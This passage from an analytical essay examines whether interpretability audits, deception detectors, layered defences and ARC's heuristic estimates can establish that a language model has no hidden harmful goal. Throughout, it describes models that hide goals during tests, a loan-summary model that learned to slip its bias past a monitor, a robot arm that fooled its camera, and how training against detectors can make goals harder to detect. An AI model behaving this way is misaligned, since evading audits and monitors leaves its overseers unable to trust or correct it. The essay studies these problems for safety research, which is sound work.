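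The crossword approach would also help with the traffic controller. Someone who had labelled A and c correctly and then traced how the controller chooses a route would notice that it multiplies them. The approach is therefore much stronger than a bare list, because it makes researchers account for the connections between parts.

The crossword comparison makes the method look better than it is in one respect, though, because somebody designs a crossword to have one solution in familiar words, and nobody designed a network that way. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, an exchange on an AI safety forum, includes the related objection that a neural network is already a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing those were enough to work out what the values inside it mean, nobody would need interpretability research. Researchers have all the constraints from the start,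 in the weights. They lack the right set of meanings, and several sets might fit about equally well, as the Clock and Pizza formulas almost did for modular addition.

The constraints on a neuron's label are also weakest where an auditor most needs them. A common neuron has many neighbours and is active on many texts, so a wrong label soon conflicts with other evidence. If a neuron also has a rare behaviour that appears once in 100 million tokens, a label that ignores it will produce almost no conflicts and will fit everything researchers have seen. Even if only two neurons in a network remain unexplained, they could contain the exception that the audit was supposed to find.

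AI agents will have to do most of the labelling. A person who spent one minute on each pole of Qwen3-32B, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 27 years, and the leading models are far larger. Olah raised the possibility of using AI for this in 2023, but worried that investigators would have to trust the model that helped them audit the safety of AI. He thought that people might find ways around the problem, but that many of these would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. When one model writes millions of labels, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. If that model consistently overlooks some kind of behaviour, its labels could all leave it out and still fit together perfectly.

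## Whether partial understanding can justify confidence about values

Nobody can yet verify a language model's goals in the way the plans for designed AI required. But people often have good reason to trust things they only partly understand. An inspector who has tested some of a bridge's bolts has learned something about the bridge. Researchers who understand part of a network might likewise have grounds for some confidence about its values. How much confidence is justified depends on how they draw conclusions about the rest of the network from the parts they have examined.

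### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models trained in a certain way have a harmful hidden goal. An audit catches 75% of these goals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't have one. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the audit misses 25 of them. Of the other 900, it passes 855. So 880 models pass, and 25 of them (about 2.8%) have a hidden goal.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

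P(hidden goal, given a clean result) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A clean result from this audit reduces the risk of a hidden goal by more than two-thirds, even though nobody understands the whole network. A flag would be more informative. It raises the risk from 10% to 62.5%, because 75 of the 120 flagged models have a hidden goal.

But suppose the audit really catches only 25% of hidden goals. Then 930 models pass, 75 of them with a hidden goal, and the risk after a clean result is about 8%, hardly better than with no audit at all. These are the results for other catch rates:

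| Hidden goals the audit catches | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If the audit catches only 5% of hidden goals, it flags models with and without them equally often, so it provides no information. To get the risk below one in 1,000, it would have to catch more than 99% of hidden goals.

The auditors would write the same clean report in every row, so no one can determine from the report alone which row applies. The false alarm rate matters much less. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the 2.8% would rise only to 3.4%. The starting figure of 10% matters a lot, and it is a guess. Someone who starts at 50% would still be at 21% after the system passes the better audit.

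### Why nobody knows the catch rate

Researchers can measure a catch rate on planted goals, but the experiments with seven training methods showed that this rate depends heavily on how they plant the goals. Someone who thinks that catch rates of 25% and 75% are equally likely for a real goal can average them and get a risk of 5.5%. The calculation is reasonable, but the weights come from that person's judgment, not the audit.

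A better measurement would need real examples of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some goal. They explain what counts using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone else.

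A useful detector has to catch models that deceive deliberately, as a bluffing poker player does, but many of the available examples may be closer to an opossum playing dead by reflex. One group of researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model had probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to make Alice believe anything in particular. A detector could catch every case like this and miss a model that was planning to deceive its developers, or the reverse.

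A model that summarised loan applications is harder to classify. Its trainers deliberately rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its bias on purpose, or just have picked up a habit of writing critically about certain people. If a detector flags this model, researchers can't tell whether the flag is correct or a false alarm until they know which explanation is true.

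Researchers often get models to deceive by asking them to play a role, such as a secret agent guarding a hidden facility. It is unclear whether a model that lies in this role intends to deceive anyone or is following instructions in a story. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, so a false statement might be honest.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see what the behaviour depends on. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, without needing the toilet, may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that explanation becomes more likely. Researchers can test a model in the same way by changing what the user seems to know. But each example then needs its own investigation. Fine-tuning a model to have a known flaw doesn't avoid this problem, because its motives are about as hard to establish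 as those of an ordinary model.

### Several imperfect layers

If no single method is reliable enough, developers could use several. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, recommends treating interpretability as one layer of a "defence-in-depth strategy". He used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a clever enough deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

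Nanda now thinks this argument depends on judging the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability, which include superposition and errors in its best tools. Unless there is a breakthrough, he expects neither method to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He told Wiblin in an interview that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". Wiblin compares the layered approach to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

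How much the layers help depends on whether their holes line up. Suppose there are three layers, and each misses 20% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, a dangerous model gets past all three with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose that 5% of dangerous models can get past any layer, perhaps because they recognise every test. If each layer still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 15.8% of the remaining models, and the chance of getting past all three is

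0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%

This is nearly seven times as high, and no number of further layers with the same weakness would bring it below 5%.

There are reasons to expect evidence from interpretability to be partly independent of evidence from other methods. Nanda hopes that interpretability will add a "de-correlated signal", and a model that has learned to say the right things hasn't necessarily learned to change its activations. Methods that work from outside the model include having a second model read its written reasoning, questioning many copies of it separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. One could also edit the model's reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested.

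But several of these layers could fail for the same reason. If a model recognises an audit and behaves well, its answers will look good, and its activations may contain no bad plan to find. The same people also design most of the layers, using the same ideas about what a bad goal looks like. The layer that relies on reading a model's reasoning could also disappear. In the comments on Nanda's post, a researcher who works on limiting the harm from untrustworthy models thought that future systems might well reason in a form that people can't read.

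Researchers could measure how often different methods miss the same goals by planting goals in a model and recording which methods miss each one. They can't do this for goals that arise by accident, because a goal that every method missed would not appear in their records.

Another commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception it contained. MIPS did something similar when it replaced small networks with readable programs. In a language model, though, researchers might not fully understand even the "understood" part. One reply in the discussion pointed out that the exact strengths of the features in a dictionary could carry information that their labels don't capture, and that many rules that make sense individually could produce something unexpected together.

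### Estimates without proof

The layers all depend on researchers observing a model and hoping that what they saw is representative. A proof doesn't, but worst-case assumptions spoiled many of the compact proofs for small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method between observation and proof. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed in an interview (Filan, 2023), describes "heuristic arguments" that treat quantities as unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. When there are many small errors with unknown signs, this gives their typical total rather than the worst possible one.

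A heuristic argument also differs from a sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do, a sampler would estimate 53%, assuming the rest are similar. A heuristic argument starts from a default estimate of 50%, treats each number as unrelated to the others, and adjusts only for the 1,000 checked, which gives about 50.000003%.

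ARC's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This is sensible for a system that might be deceptive, since a deceptive system would also behave well in tests. The rule applies to parts of the model too, so if two neurons are active together on 100 samples, one cannot assume that they usually are.

For a neural network, the estimate starts with the distribution of inputs and works out the distribution of activations at each layer. In the simplest case, the inputs are independent random numbers that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A neuron's weighted sum of them also follows a bell curve, with variance

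s² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

where the w's are its weights. If the neuron then applies a ReLU, its average activation is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Nobody has to run an input through the neuron to find this out. A program can pass such averages to the next layer, together with variances, correlations and further numbers that describe the shape of the distribution, and continue until it reaches the output. Mathematicians call these numbers cumulants, and using more of them usually gives a better estimate.

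ARC's latest published result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks made only of layers of neurons. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use theory and experiments to show that, if the layers are wide enough, this kind of estimate reaches a given accuracy with substantially less computation than running samples through the network. The method did particularly well at estimating the probabilities of rare events.

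Sampling is weakest for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in 100 million, someone who tests a million random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An estimate of the whole distribution can give the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Suppose the model causes a catastrophe when an internal score exceeds 6, and the score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a catastrophe is then about one in a billion.

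Such an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about the extremes. If the standard deviation were really 1.2, the catastrophe would be about 290 times more likely. Rare events can also become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few of today's inputs would trigger the change in behavior, but most inputs in 2032 might.

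### From random networks to trained ones

The MLPs in ARC's result had random weights, as a network does before training. In a trained network, quantities that would otherwise be unrelated may be related because training has made them work together. Hilton's team has tried several methods on small trained transformers with one to four layers, but a leading language model is far larger, and its input is real-world text rather than numbers from a known distribution.

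ARC plans to watch training, detect each new piece of structure as it forms, and use it to correct the estimate. An ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign.

He also gives a theoretical reason for monitoring training as well as inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code, in any practical amount of time, than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could find its goals by analysing them, however good the tools were. There is no evidence that ordinary training does this, but the possibility means that access to every weight doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out the network's goals.

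ARC has also hoped to detect good results that come about in the wrong way, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* illustrates the problem with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Someone who could explain that the picture usually looks right because the fingers are around the ball might notice when it looks right for another reason, without needing a list of possible tricks in advance. In the traffic controller, this could reveal that reported accidents had fallen because a camera was off.

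The robot arm learned its trick during training, so the trick became its normal behaviour. An anomaly detector would therefore need some examples that people already knew to be genuine. It would also have to distinguish a harmful new mechanism from a harmless one that appeared only because the situation was unfamiliar. According to the ARC post, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. ARC's results so far make estimation without sampling more credible, but they don't give a probability that a particular language model has a bad goal.

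### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Companies and regulators have to decide about models before this research is finished. One way to organise what they know is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a language model might make three claims:

1. The model behaves well in tests.
2. It would behave similarly in real use.
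3. If it didn't, monitoring and limits on its access would prevent a catastrophe.

Behavioural tests can support the first claim. Internal evidence is most useful for the second, as when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and found that the 0% rate of misbehaviour had been misleadingly low. The third claim doesn't require knowing the model's values, and it can make a safety case much stronger without increasing confidence about them.

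*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026), a position paper, argues that laws and guidelines increasingly call for more than tests can establish. It reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and examines seven closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. For each of the seven, independent evaluators with their normal access could not check everything the rules expect developers to show. SB-53 addresses catastrophic risk, as an earlier California bill, SB-1047, did, but drops that bill's requirement for a third-party safety determination.

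They mainly argue that a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record as a model that never had the goal. They accept that tests are often enough to show that a model has a capability, or to limit its bias, but not to prove that a hidden goal is absent. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from the test.

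By Bayes' rule, a clean test result doesn't change the probability of a hidden goal if the model hides its goal perfectly, because the catch rate then equals the false alarm rate. If the model sometimes reveals its goal, a clean result lowers that probability, though it still can't verify that there is no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu's case is strongest against people who treat a lower probability as verification.

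A mathematical result supports their view of the limits of testing. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, asked how many labelled examples one needs to be certain that a trained system computes exactly the intended function. For several kinds of system, even a little more capacity than the task needs can make the number grow exponentially. For example, suppose the spare capacity is just enough to give a wrong answer on any one input. A set of examples that leaves out an input can't rule out an error there, so one would have to test every input. For inputs of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ tests. Someone who would accept a small chance of error could need far fewer.

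Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give evaluators internal evidence as well: linear probes, activation patching (copying activity from one run of a model into another) and comparisons of a model before and after training. They consider interpretability necessary but not yet mature, so they don't claim this evidence would be enough. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. With a 95% detection rate, a clean result would reduce the 10% risk in the earlier example to about 0.6%.

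But that assumes the probes would work as well on a real hidden goal. Their builders also had to label the deceptive answers first. When a commenter raised similar figures, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Seth and Sankarapu also cite the first auditing game, in which the teams with interpretability tools did better than the team without them, but that team also lacked the training data.

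Internal evidence can make a safety case worse if people trust it too much. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A company that relaxed its monitoring because a probe found nothing could take more risk than one that never used the probe.

### Finding a bad goal is not the same as having a good one

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky made two objections that would matter even if researchers could read an AI's goals fairly well. The first is that researchers could learn that a moderately capable AI plans to kill people and still not know how to build a more capable one without such plans. A developer could refuse to run the dangerous system, but a less careful competitor might then build another.

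An audit does at least let developers discard a model that fails and train another. If 10% of attempts produce a hidden goal, and each attempt is independent, the first model to pass the better audit has a 2.8% chance of having one. But this works only because most attempts don't produce a hidden goal. If 90% did, 225 of the 320 models that passed would still have one, or about 70%. Developers would then need a better training method. The audit doesn't provide one, though it might help them tell whether a new method was working.

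Yudkowsky's second objection is that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards a network partly for having fewer of them and partly for having ones that are harder to detect. Suppose developers keep training the original 1,000 models until the audit flags none. Of the 75 with detectable goals, perhaps 50 lose the goal and 25 come to represent it in a way the audit misses. The number of models with hidden goals falls from 100 to 50, but all 1,000 now pass, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, compared with 2.8% before. Developers who knew that the number of hidden goals had halved, but still thought the audit caught 75% of them, would put the risk at 1.4%.

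The split between 50 and 25 is invented, and the real one would depend on the detector and on how easily training could change the network's representations. Developers can partly protect themselves by keeping one detector out of training, as Anthropic did with its feature readings for Mythos Preview. But if a company keeps changing its training until those readings look good, it is also selecting for good readings, only more slowly.

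The objection applies most directly to ARC, which intends to train models to lower its estimate of how often they would cause a catastrophe. ARC therefore wants an estimate that stays accurate even when training pushes the model to make it misleadingly low. ARC has shown much less than this so far.

### Whether there is a definite goal to read

An audit can be right or wrong about a model's goal only if the model has one. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argued for "propositional interpretability", which would describe an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. One of the central challenges he sets is "thought logging", keeping a record of all the system's relevant attitudes over time. Current tools are some way from this because they mostly detect concepts rather than attitudes towards them.

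There may also be no fact about the system's goals for the log to record. Smith and colleagues think that claims about the beliefs and goals of current language models are at best difficult to establish and may be underdetermined. Imagine that Yudkowsky's traffic controller is a neural network, trained in a city where a camera records every accident. Reducing accidents there is the same as reducing reported accidents, so training favours neither goal over the other. In a city with fewer cameras, the network might try to reduce real accidents on some roads and reported accidents on others, depending on something as irrelevant as the name of the road. Its weights would determine what it did on each road, but neither "wants fewer accidents" nor "wants fewer reports" would describe it correctly.

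Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on what it represents. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps, as well as its answers, match the network's. The Clock and the Pizza would therefore be different explanations even though both give the right sum, and a researcher could be wrong about which one a network uses.

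This is a good reply to the idea that every interpretation is just the researcher's story, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation includes a goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb, and a faithful explanation of the badly trained controller would be a list of such rules. They also only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

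Auditors could ask what the controller would do instead of what it wants. For example, they could ask whether it would ever switch off a camera to reduce the number of reports. That question has a definite answer for every input, whether or not the controller has a goal. But goals were useful to the planners because they summarised behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. If a system has no definite goal, auditors have to work through those situations themselves.

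### The gap that a proof would leave

It would be unfair to hold interpretability to a standard that designed AI could not have met. Even a correct formal proof about handwritten code shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose a city's engineers specify that a traffic controller must choose the route with the fewest reported accidents, since those are the ones they can count. They write the program themselves and prove that it always does this. The controller will still send cars along a more dangerous route if fewer accidents are reported there.

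They could rewrite the specification to refer to real accidents, but then they would have to decide whether a scraped bumper counts, how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and whether the controller may prevent every accident by closing every road. Each answer could be precise enough for a proof and still not be what people in the city want.

For a general AI, the specification would have to cover far more than traffic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post lists "something to align to" among its plan's requirements, meaning a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. The post notes that nobody has found a concise set of mathematical rules that captures morality. It says the best current plans combine deferring to what the user will later decide with deferring to the AI's guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. Both require the AI to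 make things better by the user's eventual judgment without manipulating that judgment, which is itself a technical problem. The post describes this as the most neglected part of ARC's work.

Designed AI would have given certainty only that a system's values matched its specification, not that they were good, and its planners knew this. Yudkowsky's 2008 guarantee covered the AI's criterion for choosing actions, not the results, and he spent much of *Creating Friendly AI* on how a system might correct mistakes its programmers had made in describing what they wanted.

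A designed AI's specification would have been very valuable because its builders could have read it, argued about it and changed it, knowing that the system would follow whatever they agreed on. With a trained network, people choose a training objective that only roughly matches what they want, and the network may then learn to pursue something else. Interpretability could help with the second mismatch by showing what the network has learned. The builders of a designed AI would also have faced the first mismatch.
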